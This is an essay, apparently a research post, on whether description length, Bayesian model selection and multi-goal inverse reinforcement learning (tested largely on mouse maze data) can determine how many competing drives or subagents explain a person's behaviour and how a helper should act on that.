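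Suppose the probability that a person accepts a snack rises steadily from 10% just after a meal to 90% just before the next, and people offer her snacks evenly throughout that time. A sloping line describes this with two numbers. An observer whose code allows only selves with fixed probabilities must approximate the line with steps, each a separate self. Every additional self takes two more numbers, its probability of accepting a snack and the time it takes over.

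The table gives the best number of selves for records of different lengths, assuming each parameter takes ½ log₂ n bits. The last two columns exclude the bits that encode the unavoidable randomness of her choices.

| Snacks offered | Best number of selves | Bits with that many selves | Bits with one changing drive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | 15 | 7 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 47 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 7 | 129 | 13 |

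The description with a single drive is always shorter, but an observer can choose it only if the code can express sloping lines. Otherwise the observer first divides the woman into a hungry self and a sated self, and eventually into seven selves, even though she hasn't changed.

Models of addiction differ in a similar way. As Fudenberg and Levine describe it, Laibson modeled a single rational agent who sees either a green or a red light. How much he enjoys a drug under each light depends on how often he has taken it under that light before. He can end up never taking it, always taking it, or taking it only under one of the lights. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel gave the agent a "hot" mode, in which he takes the drug whether or not his "cool" self wants him to. Self-control is impossible in the hot mode and takes no effort in the cool mode.

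Laibson's model and Bernheim and Rangel's model both fit an addict who takes the drug only when the light is red. In Laibson's he is doing what he wants, while in Bernheim and Rangel's he is making a mistake that a helper should try to prevent. Fudenberg and Levine doubt that observed choices differ much between someone who regrets a mistake and someone who regrets what he did when self-control was unusually hard.

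Splitting a woman into a hungry self and a full self seems wrong by every standard when the only difference is ordinary hunger. The same system controls her appetite before and after lunch, and few people think they become someone else by eating. A friend who believed in the two selves might try to be fair to both, but the woman only needs someone to remember that she will be hungry at four o'clock.

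In other cases the split may be right. Someone who puts sandwiches in her bag is looking after her later self, while someone who gives a neighbor the key to her refrigerator expects to be in conflict with that self. Schelling saw the same difference between his two hotel guests, and behavior can reveal it. Bénabou and Pycia suggest a compromise for such conflicts. They keep one Planner and one Doer but let a cue strengthen the Doer, so the odds of giving in rise in proportion to the cue's strength. The observer then needs no extra subagent for each state of the body.

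### More data, more subagents

The seven hungry selves are an example of misspecification, where none of the models being compared is exactly true. In such cases, more data can make the estimated number of subagents less accurate.

Suppose Ruth's worker and comfort-seeker take turns at random, and an observer records how many minutes she works each evening. The comfort-seeker's evenings cluster around 20 minutes and the worker's around 180. Statisticians would fit a finite mixture model, in which each observation comes from one of k sources, and would often assume that each source's observations follow a bell curve. Ruth's clusters won't have exactly that shape, if only because a bell curve extends below zero and minutes worked can't.

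Cai, Campbell and Broderick (2020), in *Finite Mixture Models Do Not Reliably Learn the Number of Components*, proved that even the slightest error of this kind makes the estimated number of sources rise without limit as the data accumulate. The observer starts by giving some probability to every number of sources, then updates on the data. If the true distribution isn't a finite mixture of the assumed shapes, but such mixtures can come arbitrarily close to it, the probability of any particular number of sources, including the true one, falls to zero.

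The proof combines two facts:

1. With more data, nearly all the probability goes to mixtures that are very close to the true distribution.
2. For any fixed k, mixtures with at most k components can't get closer to the true distribution than a certain distance. If they could, the true distribution would itself be a mixture with at most k components.

So whatever k the observer has in mind, mixtures that small eventually lose to larger ones. The result also holds for the corresponding version of MDL, because the most probable number of sources is also the one with the shortest code. The result doesn't cover cases like Theo's, in which different mixtures produce identical frequencies.

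Cai and colleagues also fitted mixtures of bell curves to artificial samples of 50 to 10,000 numbers. The estimated number of sources settled at the correct value when the numbers came from one or two bell curves, but it kept rising as the samples grew when they came from one or two Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and thicker tails. It also kept rising when 99% of the data came from two bell curves and 1% from a Laplace distribution elsewhere on the scale. Three sources would have been a reasonable estimate in that case, but the theorem implies that the estimate doesn't stop at three.

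The same thing happened with real data on gene activity in mouse brain cells. With 100 cells, the method found as many cell types as biologists had identified. As Cai and colleagues added more of the 3,008 cells, the estimate rose. Setting a maximum doesn't solve the problem, because the estimate then typically moves to the maximum.

In the artificial samples, the extra sources are wrong as a description of the mechanism, since the experimenters knew how many sources there were. But the larger mixture does describe the data more accurately, because several bell curves added together can imitate one Laplace distribution. The mistake is to treat each curve as a separate part of the mechanism. If a friend of Ruth's made that mistake and gave every subagent an equal say, the friend would favor whichever of her two drives took more bell curves to fit.

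Ruth may have more than two parts, perhaps dozens, but a count that rises as the record gets longer is not evidence of this, because the count also rises for data from a single source. Cai and colleagues allow that estimates from a limited sample may still be useful if the researcher takes the sample size into account. An observer of Ruth could at least compare the number of subagents found in 100 evenings with the number found in 1,000.

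### When extra complexity makes predictions worse

In those experiments, more components at least improved the overall fit, but Grünwald and Langford constructed a case in which a common two-part form of MDL keeps selecting a bad rule over a good one even as data accumulates. The good rule is wrong 20% of the time, while each of infinitely many bad rules is wrong 35% of the time. All the bad rules are correct on the easy cases, which make up 30% of the total, and each is correct on a random half or so of the rest.

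After 10,000 cases, listing the good rule's errors takes about 7,200 bits. But among about 2⁷⁰⁰⁰ bad rules, one has probably been right about all 7,000 hard cases by luck. Naming that rule takes about 7,000 bits, and it has no errors to list, so its description is shorter. It will be wrong on 35% of new cases. As more data arrive, a different bad rule fits them by luck, and the method never returns to the good rule.

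An observer who can invent endless triggers for a second self runs a similar risk. Some combination of the weather, the day of the week and what Ruth had for lunch will fit her past lapses perfectly. The theorem requires an infinite supply of rules whose descriptions grow only slowly, so an observer who limits the triggers in advance avoids this risk. Grünwald and Langford also describe a different way of weighing errors against length that eventually finds the good rule.

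Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found that the standard Bayesian method can fail at a more ordinary problem, fitting a curve to points. In their simulation, they tossed a coin for each point. If it came up heads, the point had a random horizontal position and a height of zero plus noise; if tails, the point was exactly at the origin. The best available model was also the simplest, a flat line at zero. But as the data increased, the method favored more and more complicated curves, which predicted badly.

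The method failed because all the models assumed the same amount of noise everywhere, but half the data points had none. When Grünwald and van Ommen made the noise uniform, the standard method worked very well. The same problem could arise with a person who is perfectly predictable on the half of her evenings when she teaches a class and erratic on the rest. BIC and other criteria that researchers often use instead also had serious problems in the simulation.

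The complicated curves won without any mistake in counting bits. Grünwald and van Ommen explain that a weighted combination of them compressed the data better than the best single model, and that this is why it did worse at predicting the height of the next point. That is a problem for someone who wants to predict Ruth's evenings or help her with them, but not for someone who only wants to compress the data.

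Their remedy is to count the data less by a factor η, which they call the learning rate. In terms of description length, the observer minimizes

L(H) + η·L(D|H),

where η = 1 is the ordinary method. Grünwald and van Ommen choose η from the data, and in one of their examples it came out at about 0.4. Predictions improved greatly when the models were wrong and hardly suffered when they were right. They caution that nobody knew how often such failures occur in real data.

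An η of 0.4 means that each bit used to describe a new subagent has to save 2.5 bits in describing the person's choices. This would remove some spurious subagents, but it would also miss more of the drives that rarely affect behavior. Ines's conscience was worth including after nine refusals in 10,000 choices, but with this η it would take 26 refusals.

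## What happens when the number of drives is fitted to real behavior?

Researchers have tried to count the goals behind real behavior, mostly in mice. They use inverse reinforcement learning but fit K reward functions instead of one. In most of these models, only one reward function controls behavior at a time, so each is like a subagent that takes turns with the others.

### Early models

The early models assigned one goal to each complete trajectory (a sequence of situations and actions). In *Apprenticeship Learning About Multiple Intentions*, Babeş-Vroman, Marivate and colleagues (2011) sorted trajectories into K groups, choosing K by hand, and fitted a reward function to each. In one test they simulated two travelers crossing a grid, one who avoided puddles and one who ignored them. With K set to five, the method produced two different policies and three copies of them. Someone had to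 inspect the groups to see that there were only two kinds of traveler.

Babeş-Vroman and colleagues also recorded a person driving a simulated car in four styles, which ranged from avoiding every collision to hitting every car with no concern for staying on the road. They set K to six and measured how well a learner could then pursue one style's goals, so the test doesn't show whether the data favored four goals over six.

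*Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Multiple Reward Functions* (Choi and Kim, 2012) removed the need to set K. In its model, trajectories join existing groups or start new ones by the rule that Correa and colleagues used for subroutines, so a trajectory is more likely to join a larger group. In a simulated highway task with three drivers, the estimated number of groups averaged 3.1 or 3.3, depending on the model's prior assumptions about rewards. But the simulated drivers had fixed reward functions of the kind in the model. With real behavior, the estimate could keep growing as the record gets longer, as it did in Cai and colleagues' mixtures.

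A single trajectory can also contain more than one goal. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Locally Consistent Reward Functions* (Nguyen et al., 2015) gives the example of a driver who sets out on the highway to get lunch and changes route because of a toll. Later models therefore let the goal change at any step.

### Fitting and counting goals

The usual method has six steps:

1. Choose K, and assume K reward functions and a switching process. In a simple version, a table gives the probability of moving from each goal to each other goal at the next step.
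2. Assume a planner. Under goal k, the animal takes action a in situation s with a probability proportional to exp(Q_k(s, a)), where Q_k is the immediate reward plus the discounted reward it can expect later.
3. Start with random guesses about the rewards and the switching. For every step in the record, calculate the probability that each goal was in control.
4. Refit each reward function, weighting every step by the probability that this goal was in control, and refit the switching process. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the results settle.
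5. Score the fitted model, either with BIC or by how well it predicts trajectories left out of the fitting.
6. Do the same for other values of K and pick the best score.

Suppose the current guess is that Ruth's worker is in control with probability 0.3. She works with probability 0.9 when the worker is in control and 0.2 when the comfort-seeker is. If she works one evening, the probability that the worker was in control is 0.27/(0.27 + 0.14), or 0.66. The observer therefore gives that evening a weight of 0.66 when refitting the worker's reward function and 0.34 when refitting the comfort-seeker's.

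The model gave that evening a total probability of 0.41, so encoding it takes 1.3 bits. A held-out score averages these code lengths over new data. It measures L(D|H) but leaves out L(H), so a complicated model scores worse only if its extra goals make its predictions worse.

Step 2 rules out Armstrong and Mindermann's degenerate pairs by assumption, so good scores for these models are no evidence against the no-free-lunch argument.

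### Thirsty mice in a maze

Much of the recent work uses the same recordings, made by Rosenberg and colleagues, who let mice run freely in the dark for seven hours in a maze with 127 locations. Ten of the mice were short of water and could drink at one end point, at most once every 90 seconds. Another ten were not short of water and could not drink in the maze.

Four groups have analyzed these data with different combination rules. Ashwood, Jha and Pillow (2022), in *Dynamic Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Characterizing Animal Behavior*, added together maps of how rewarding each location is, using weights that change smoothly over time. The other three groups assumed that one goal controls the mouse at a time. In Zhu, De La Crompe and colleagues (2023), *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation*, the next goal depends only on the current one. In Ke,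 Wu and colleagues (2025), *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Switching Rewards and History Dependency*, it also depends on where the mouse is. In Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, it depends on the trajectory so far, which a neural network summarizes.

| Study | Record | K tried | Basis for choosing K | K chosen | Effect of one more goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
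| Ashwood and colleagues | Thirsty mice, 200 short trajectories | 1–4 | Held-out prediction | 2 (water, home) | Little change; the water map appears again |
| Ashwood and colleagues | Other mice, 207 short trajectories | 1–4 | Held-out prediction | 2 (explore, home) | Worse prediction |
| Zhu and colleagues | Thirsty mice, 200 short trajectories | 1–4 | BIC | 2 (thirsty, tired) | Worse BIC |
| Zhu and colleagues | Other mice, 207 short trajectories | 1–4 | BIC | 2 (exploring, tired) | Worse BIC |
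| Ke and colleagues | Thirsty mice, 238 long trajectories | 2–5 | Best fit | 3 (water, home, explore) | Worse fit |
| Sheng and colleagues | Thirsty mice, 238 long trajectories | 1–6 | Ease of interpretation | 3 (water, home, explore) | Better prediction |

The disagreement over whether mice have two goals or three probably comes partly from which parts of the recordings each study used. Ashwood and colleagues kept only trajectories that resembled one another, because their method requires it. Those trajectories were only about 20 steps long, according to Ke and colleagues, who instead cut the full recordings into pieces of 500 steps. Selecting similar trajectories would remove much of a mouse's wandering, and with it the evidence for a goal of exploring.

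The number of goals also depends on how much detail each goal can have. Ke and colleagues let the reward for a location depend on where the mouse had just been. In explore mode, a mouse already at the water port gained more by leaving (1.0) than by staying (0.4), as expected, since it can't drink again for 90 seconds. Versions without this memory, or without switching that depended on location, labeled some stretches as water-seeking even though the mouse never visited the port during them. But even in the better model, "explore" isn't cleanly separate from "water", because explore mode gave a mouse arriving from elsewhere a reward of 0.7 for reaching the port.

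### Did the goals match what experimenters knew?

Ashwood and colleagues' model found a water goal in the thirsty mice but not in the others, and so did Zhu and colleagues' model. Neither model had information about which mice were thirsty or where the water was, so these results are good evidence that the models can detect what attracts an animal.

It is weaker evidence that they can detect thirst, because the two groups differed in whether they could drink in the maze as well as in whether they needed to. A mouse can't run to a water port it has no access to. A better test would give every mouse the port and vary only how thirsty it is. If thirst is a separate drive, the pull of the water should change while the pull of the entrance stays about the same.

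No independent evidence confirms the other goals. Ashwood and colleagues call the drive toward the entrance "home", while Zhu and colleagues call it "tired". The difference matters to a helper, since a tired mouse might be happy with a nest anywhere in the maze.

The maze models also pool the trajectories of ten mice. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf point out in *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning* (2011) that demonstrations can come from one expert doing different tasks or from different experts doing the same task. So two goals found in the pooled data might partly reflect differences between mice. Each trajectory comes from a single mouse, so switches between goals within a trajectory are better evidence that one animal has several goals.

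Zhu and colleagues avoided pooling in another experiment, where they fitted models to nine mice individually. Each thirsty mouse chose repeatedly between two spouts, only one of which gave water, and the water moved to the other spout once the mouse was choosing well. BIC made two goals and three both look reasonable. Zhu and colleagues chose three, partly for biological interpretability:

- Under "exploitation", the mouse returned to a spout that had just given water and left one that hadn't. It chose correctly 86% of the time.
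- Under "disengaged", it returned after a success but chose at random after a failure, and was correct 64% of the time.
- Under "exploration", it tended to switch spouts whatever had just happened, and was correct 56% of the time.

All three strategies could be ways of getting water. An observer who counts them as subagents is counting strategies, and a mouse with three strategies may have only one drive. Zhu and colleagues say that setting K by hand lets researchers choose "the level of abstraction" that interests them. That is a sensible way to study behavior, but it means K depends partly on the researcher's interests.

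### Why stop at three?

Sheng and colleagues report the most complete set of scores for different values of K. The table shows their held-out scores for the maze converted to bits, assuming they used natural logarithms, and the gain from each extra goal multiplied by the 119,000 steps in the record.

| Goals | Bits per step | Bits saved by the last goal added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.26 | – |
| 2 | 1.10 | 19,000 |
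| 3 | 0.93 | 19,600 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 10,100 |
| 5 | 0.79 | 7,100 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 4,200 |

Prediction was still improving at six goals. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the task has two obvious events, drinking and going home, which leaves exploration as a third goal, and because Ke and colleagues had also used three. The fourth goal still saves about half as many bits as the third, although Sheng and colleagues describe the scores as reaching a plateau at four.

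By a rough count, BIC's penalty would lead the observer to choose five goals. Each goal needs a reward for each of four actions at 127 locations, plus about 130 numbers in the network, or roughly 640 numbers. At 8.4 bits each, that is about 5,400 bits. The fourth and fifth goals save more than this, and the sixth saves less. For mice from the same experiment, the answer is two with Zhu and colleagues' model and BIC, three by Sheng and colleagues' judgment, and five with BIC's penalty applied to Sheng and colleagues' scores.

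But the scores behind the count of five may exaggerate the value of extra goals. The inputs to the network that weights the goals at each step include the mouse's current action. If one goal favors turning left and another favors turning right, the network can give more weight to the first when the mouse turns left. With more goals to choose from, it can match more actions this way, whether or not the goals are real. A receiver reconstructing the mouse's actions doesn't yet know the next one, so probabilities calculated this way don't correspond to a usable code.

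Sheng and colleagues argue that fitting more goals than the true number of behavioral modes splits the record into pieces that nobody can name. This is a weak reason to distrust the extra goals, because nobody knows the true number for a mouse, and a real drive needn't have a name in English. Their rule favors goals that people already expect mice to have, much like a code that assigns short codewords to familiar motives.

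They also applied their model to recordings of people operating a robot arm by remote control. With four goals, they found recognizable phases: moving toward or away from an object, grasping it, carrying it, and idling. Here too the score kept improving as goals were added, from 1.68 bits per step with four to 1.19 with six, but the extra goals mostly captured small adjustments of the gripper. The four phases help describe the behavior, but they are not separate drives. Someone who wants a cup on a shelf approaches, grasps and carries it for the same reason, so a helper who tried to be fair to both grasping and carrying would misunderstand the task.

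### Goals that alternate and drives that compete

Ruth's worker and comfort-seeker both influence her every evening, whereas a switching model puts one goal in control at each step. If the observer isn't sure which goal is in control, the model averages the action probabilities for each goal, which is linear pooling. A mouse that is both thirsty and tired might take a route that suits both needs, although neither need alone would favor it. A switching model may need a third goal to predict that route well, and the observer would then count a compromise between two drives as a third drive.

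Ashwood and colleagues' model lets drives compete at the same moment because it adds their reward maps. For a single choice with no later consequences, adding rewards works like logarithmic pooling, except that the weights needn't sum to 1. Adding rewards also brings back the problem of many equally good splits.

Suppose the water map W has weight 3 at some moment and the home map H has weight 1. An observer could replace them with the maps W + H and W − H, with weights 2 and 1:

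2(W + H) + (W − H) = 3W + H.

The same replacement works at every other moment, with different weights. If the observer also rescales the maps, the replacement leaves the penalties in Ashwood and colleagues' method unchanged, because the method uses the same smoothness setting for every map. So describing the mouse as having separate wishes for water and home scores the same as describing it as having a general liking for both places and a separate preference for one over the other. There is good evidence that the rewards change along two dimensions, but the record isn't enough to determine which two drives the mouse has.

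Switching models are less prone to this problem because only one reward function explains the animal's behavior at any step. Zhu and colleagues argue that switching models also describe mice better. Their model predicted the maze data better than Ashwood and colleagues' model did, and they concluded that goals change abruptly instead of smoothly. However, their method also did better on simulated data when both models had just one goal, so part of its advantage may come from a better way of estimating rewards rather than from switching.

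The two models explain the behavior of the same thirsty mice differently. In Zhu and colleagues' model, a mouse is thirsty at first and later becomes tired. In Ashwood and colleagues' model, water and home both attract the mouse throughout, but home attracts it more strongly after about six seconds. *Learning Reusable Behavioral Motifs for Continuous Animal Behavior Modeling* (2025) likewise recovers time-varying rewards from the changing weights of several patterns of behavior, and applies the method to mice in a maze. A sudden turn toward the entrance is compatible with either model, because a gradual change in two competing drives can reverse a choice at a particular moment.

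### Good predictions from different goals

In preliminary experiments, Sheng and colleagues found that models can predict behavior about equally well but recover different goals, so accurate prediction doesn't require the right ones. A version of their model with an explicit probability for each switch scored about the same as the original, but its reward maps were harder to interpret.

The benefit of extra goals also depended on the network that chose between them. With three goals, the maze score was 0.93 bits per step with the standard network and 1.26 with a transformer. The standard network also scored 1.26 with a single goal, so an observer who had tried only the transformer would have had little reason to model the mice as having more than one goal.

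Predicting behavior in a new maze would be a harder test, but passing it wouldn't settle the matter either. Rawat and Rust describe a proof that reward functions can carry over to new environments even when the data don't fully identify them, as long as the effects of actions differ enough between the environments used for learning.

Ke and colleagues also studied 159 sequences of behavior from mice wandering in an empty arena, whose levels of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in signaling reward, had been recorded. They tried two to five goals and presented the results for five. The correlation between a goal's rewards and the mice's dopamine ranged from 0.04 to 0.48 and averaged 0.27.

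*Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) analyzes the same experiment without switching goals. It treats reward as randomly variable, estimates the whole range of rewards, and reports a correlation of about 0.3 between average reward and dopamine. The two studies calculated their correlations differently, so the comparison is rough. Still, the dopamine data give no clear reason to prefer five goals to one variable reward.

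## Can description length break a tie after other evidence is in?

As a tie-breaker, MDL chooses only among decompositions that fit all the other evidence equally well, so a shorter one can't win if it fits the person's behavior worse. For Ines, the accountant who refused three times to sign a false statement, the observer keeps the decomposition that includes a conscience, because it correctly predicts three choices that the one without it gets wrong. But the observer has to test the fit on new choices, since a list of the old ones always fits those best.

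### Why a small lead lasts

For two decompositions A and B and a record D, Bayes' rule gives

P(A|D) / P(B|D) = [P(D|A) / P(D|B)] · [P(A) / P(B)].

If A and B are behaviorally equivalent, the first ratio on the right is always 1, so the observer ends with the same odds they started with. Under the prior that corresponds to MDL, a description that is n bits shorter starts out 2ⁿ times more probable and stays that way. Ruth's single-agent reading takes 15.3 bits, and the reading with a worker and a comfort-seeker takes 17.3. If these are the only candidates, the single-agent reading has a probability of 80% before her friend has watched her at all, and watching ten years of ordinary evenings doesn't change it.

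The same problem arises in statistical models with parameters that the data can't fully determine. Poirier (1998), in *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, pointed out that a Bayesian can always analyze such a model by starting with a proper prior, but some quantities will have the same probabilities after the data as before. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Volpicella (2020), in *Uncertain identification*, proved that the probabilities of whole models also never change if no possible data could tell the models apart and the observer has the same expectations about the data under each.

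The condition about expectations is easy to miss. Suppose the friend thinks that a single agent is equally likely to give the future any weight from 0 to 1, and that the worker is equally likely to have any evening weight from 0 to ½. A worker with weight w makes the same choices as a single agent who gives the future a weight of w/(1 − w), so the two assumptions imply slightly different expectations about Ruth. At her actual weight of ½, the probability density is 1 under the single-agent account and 8/9 under the pair. As the friend observes more evenings, the odds in favor of the single agent therefore rise by a factor of 9/8 and level off, which takes its probability from 80% to about 82%.

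The friend learns nothing about Ruth's parts from that shift. In *The relative value of interventional and observational samples*, Lungu, Dhir and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in which an observer wants to know whether A causes B or B causes A. With observations alone, the odds settle at a constant that depends on the priors and may favor either direction. An observer who doesn't know the true parameters can't tell from that constant which direction is right.

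In physics, it does no harm if evidence can never change the odds between two theories. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* imagines a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No experiment could shift the odds between that theory and general relativity, but physicists can use either one because the predictions are the same. But two accounts of a person's preferences can predict the same behavior and call for opposite help. One commenter gave the example of a coffee drinker, who may want the coffee or may want to drink less but be unable to wake up without it. An observer could also decide that her mistake is *not* taking heroin, since she would act as if she wanted it once she had tried it. Another commenter pointed out that the angels would matter to someone who cared about angels. Ruth's friend is in that position, because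 the friend cares about the parts that the two readings disagree about.

How much a lead matters depends on the stakes. Suppose hiding the remote control helps Ruth if she is a single agent and harms her if she is a worker and a comfort-seeker. If the odds are 4 to 1 that she is a single agent, the friend should hide it unless the harm would be more than four times the benefit. With a lead of 16.3 bits, like the one between the two descriptions of the restaurant customer, the harm would have to be about 80,000 times the benefit to change the decision, so the friend could rely on the shorter description in almost any case.

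### Excluding bad decompositions first

Armstrong and Mindermann call a belief about values or rationality a *normative assumption* if nobody could learn it from observation alone. They argue that people must share such assumptions, because people often agree about one another's preferences and mistakes. An observer could first rule out the decompositions that conflict with these assumptions, then choose the one with the shortest description from those that remain.

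In *Toy model of preference, bias, and extra information*, Armstrong (2021) imagines someone who bids more for milk chocolate than for dark, and whose bids drift toward any number she has just heard. The drift may be a bias, or she may enjoy naming prices close to that number. She may bid more for milk because she prefers it. Or she may prefer dark but raise her bid for milk because the seller calls it "sweet", which may either bias her or add to her enjoyment. Even in this small example, two explanations of the drift and three of the higher bids for milk make six accounts that predict the same bids. Choosing one takes log₂ 6, or about 2.6, bits of information that the bids don't contain. *Preferences and biases, the information argument* claims more generally that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than her whole policy.

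A filter can be much shorter than the values it picks out. Suppose an agent runs on a program that the observer can read. The filter searches the program for three things:

1. A part that takes the history so far and returns a number.
2. A part that takes the first part and the history, and returns an action.
3. A guarantee that the program chooses every action by running the second part on the first.

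If the search finds all three, the filter returns the first part as the agent's reward function. Otherwise it returns a reward of zero. These instructions might fit on a page, even though the reward function could be vastly longer. The check would work on many programs, but no method can carry it out on every possible program, partly because a program can be written so obscurely that its parts are hard to recognize.

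To cover subagents, the filter could check for several scoring parts and a rule that combines all their scores. If Ruth were a program with one score for benefit and another for effort, the filter would return the worker and the comfort-seeker, even though the single-agent description is 2 bits shorter, and her friend would suggest three evenings for each. If the program had one score and a discount, the filter would return the single agent, and her friend would hide the remote. Description length would not affect the choice in either case.

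The filter as stated still accepts some bad answers. The second part could take the score as an input and ignore it, or it could pick the action with the lowest score. In the latter case, the filter might return tiredness as the goal of the man who always takes the least tiring route. A better filter would also check that raising an action's score makes the agent more likely to choose it.

Labels can also mislead. Armstrong and Mindermann wrote two programs for Alice, their poker player. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls Bob's bet if the chance is above one half, so she seems to want his money. The other estimates it from Bob's behavior and calls if the chance is *below* one half, so she seems to want him to win. Reading the program can show which motive she has when her call cannot, but only if the variable named for her chance of winning really represents it.

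This filter would return zero for Ruth's brain, which has no named variables. A filter for people would need assumptions about how people work. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for finding those assumptions. In the optimistic scenario, a few labeled examples, such as that anchoring is a bias, are enough to let us use psychology papers and novels as evidence about everything else. In the pessimistic one, biases and preferences are too entangled for the examples to generalize. For instance, anchoring is formally similar to a taste, and moral feelings about purity reuse part of the emotion of disgust.

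The assumptions most people would accept don't exclude either of the leading readings of Ruth's behavior, since both give her recognizable wants with positive weights. With a more specific assumption, her friend could decide how to help her without deciding how many parts she has. If the friend assumes that people's advance plans show what they really want, the friend will hide the remote on either reading. But the friend would then be siding with the Ruth who plans at breakfast, just as Schelling sided in his essays with the self who was awake and writing.

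### Encoding more than behavior

Brain recordings, self-reports and the results of experiments can be data too. The observer then minimizes

L(H) + L(B|H) + L(E|H),

where B is the person's ordinary behavior and E is the other evidence. A decomposition that predicts E well can win even if it takes longer to state. However, H now has to say how each subagent affects brain activity or reports, and those links take bits as well.

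Experiments are especially useful because they create cases that rarely occur in everyday life. For example, a friend could separate Omar's hunger from his thirst by giving him a jug of water before two meals. If Omar then eats without drinking at both meals, those two exceptions are enough to make a separate thirst drive worth including.

Lungu and colleagues proved that an observer learns faster by intervening. When one variable affects the other and the observer can fix one of them, the probability of the wrong causal direction falls exponentially as data accumulate. In description length, the right account gains a roughly constant number of bits per observation. If an experiment on a person gained half a bit per trial, four trials would cancel a 2-bit lead that observation alone could not change. Ordinary observations can still help when the intervention is gentle, because they show how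 noisy the variables normally are. The theorem covers only two variables with a linear relation and bell-curve noise, and it requires the rival accounts to predict different results once the observer intervenes.

Ruth's friend can find such an experiment by reversing the timing of costs and benefits. The two leading readings agree about evening work, where the effort is immediate and the benefit comes later. Suppose the friend instead offers Ruth a treat tonight worth 6 in return for 8 units of effort tomorrow. The single agent would accept, because 6 − ½·8 = 2, but the worker and comfort-seeker would refuse, because ⅓·6 − ⅔·8 = −3⅓. If Ruth accepts, her friend can drop the reading with the worker and comfort-seeker.

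Unfortunately, another pair can take their place. Imagine a short-sighted self that counts only what happens now, and a far-sighted self that counts everything equally whenever it happens. They have equal weights at all times. If an action has an immediate value N and a later value F, their combined score is

½·N + ½·(N + F) = N + ½·F,

which is exactly the single agent's score. No offer could separate these two accounts, whatever its timing. On bit counts like the earlier ones, the single agent is again about 2 bits shorter. The friend again has to choose between correcting one person's mistake and arranging a compromise between two selves.

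Brain recordings might not help much to break the tie. Suppose one area of Ruth's brain responds only to what happens now, and another responds to everything. The account with two selves predicts this, but so does an account with a single agent whose brain computes both quantities before deciding. Even if suppressing the first area made Ruth work every evening, observers could still disagree about whether the treatment had silenced a self or removed her discount.

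The friend might learn more about how to help from Ruth's own reports. Sammy Martin, in a comment on Armstrong's essay, suggested comparing what people do with what they approve of, because some biases affect actions more than approval. If Ruth watches television while thinking she ought to be working, the half weight looks like a mistake, and hiding the remote would help her. If she sees nothing wrong with television in the evening, a compromise seems fairer. Martin accepted that someone would still have to label some things as biases. Armstrong warns that an observer can treat reports as mere "speech acts", like a dishonest politician's promises. Ruth's television watching and her apologies also fit an account in which she always does what she wants and apologizes because it is useful.

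Joint encoding would repair some of the earlier failures and leave others:

| Earlier failure | Extra evidence | Does it help? |
|---|---|---|
| MDL merges Omar's hunger and thirst | Water before a meal | Yes |
| Theo may be torn about money or about noise | His second choices | Yes, if he keeps to the same ordering |
| A passion and an equal dread look like mild interest | Hesitation, complaints, or a change that strengthens only one drive | Yes, unless the drives cancel there too |
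| One changing appetite becomes seven selves | More records of any kind | No, because the code still can't express a changing drive |
| An account reverses a person's values and has a planner that reverses them back | Self-reports | No, because the account can reverse the meaning of the reports too |

### Requiring a margin

A cautious observer could accept the shortest decomposition only if it leads by some minimum number of bits in several reasonable languages. Ruth's single agent would fail this test, even if the languages differed only in how they encode the number of agents:

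| Code for the number of agents | Single agent (bits) | Two selves (bits) | Probability of a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| "One" takes 1 bit, "two" takes 3 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 80% |
| Each takes 1 bit | 15.3 | 15.3 | 50% |
| "One" takes 3 bits, "two" takes 1 | 17.3 | 15.3 | 20% |

By contrast, the restaurant customer's trigger dish would pass easily against a table of all his choices.

The observer also has to decide which languages are reasonable. In any language that is c-reasonable in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense, every account of Ruth has a version with opposite values whose length is within c bits of its own, so no account can be shorter than all its rivals by more than c bits. An observer who required a larger margin would never accept an account unless a filter had already excluded the reversed ones. So the margin requirement can't replace normative assumptions.

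If neither account has the required lead, the friend still has to do something. Suppose that each evening of work is worth 2 to Ruth if she is a single agent. Hiding the remote on six evenings a week then gains 12, and hiding it on three gains 6. If she has two selves, suppose hiding it on all six evenings is worse than hiding it on three by an amount L, because one self never gets its way. Hiding it on all six is the better choice if the probability of a single agent is above

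L / (L + 6).

If L is 1, the threshold is 14%, and the friend should hide the remote on all six evenings under all three codes. If L is 30, the threshold is 83%, and hiding it on three evenings is better under all three. In both cases, the friend can know what to do without knowing how many selves Ruth has. But for any L between 1.5 and 24, what the friend should do depends on the choice of code. Measuring L on the same scale as a single agent's gains also requires an assumption that can't be inferred from Ruth's behavior.

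Giacomini and colleagues recommend a similar calculation to economists. Their example uses a standard model of monetary policy and the disputed assumption that prices don't react immediately. They found that this assumption needs a prior probability of just over 5% to support the conclusion that output falls after the central bank tightens policy. Economists who disagree about whether the assumption is true may still agree that it is at least that likely.

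### Do the assumptions do all the work?

A critic could say that description length contributes nothing to this procedure. There is no tie to break if the filter and the extra evidence leave only one decomposition, and if they leave several, which one has the shortest description depends on the code someone chose.

Armstrong argues that interpreting even a neutral-looking experiment depends on unstated assumptions. An experimenter could let the chocolate bidder choose the number she hears before bidding. If she enjoys naming prices close to that number, she should choose a low one and save money. If the number biases her and she knows it, she should choose the price she would have bid anyway. Even if she chooses that price, someone who insists that she is fully rational can say that she also enjoys naming numbers close to her true valuation. Armstrong thinks this sounds contrived only because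 people already assume that bidders want money and that anchoring is something a person would try to remove. His further claim that full rationality will always be the simpler explanation is less secure, because it depends on the unproved conjecture that sensible accounts are longer than degenerate ones.

A defender of the modest proposal can reply that a tie-breaker is meant only to remove complications that nobody has reason to believe and that no list of assumptions could exclude one at a time. For example, a filter requiring positive weights and some influence on behavior would pass infinitely many of the splits that Lee and colleagues' theorem allows, but preferring the shortest description would exclude them all.

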